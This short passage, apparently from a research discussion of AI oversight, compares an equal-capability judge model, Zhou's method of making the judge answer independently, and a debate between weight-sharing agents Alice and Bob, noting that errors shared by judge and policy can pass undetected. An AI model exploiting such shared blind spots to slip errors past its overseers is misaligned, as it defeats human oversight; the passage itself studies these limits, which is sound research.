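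A judge of equal capability can still be useful if its errors differ from the policy's. Zhou makes the judge reach its own answer, and the remedy's guarantee weakens if judge and policy tend to make the same mistakes. A critic with an opposing reward may expose an error the judge would have missed, but Bob and Alice share weights, so a misunderstanding common to both may never come up in the debate. Zhou's tests did not include a critic, and the debate study did not measure how often Alice and Bob shared an error.
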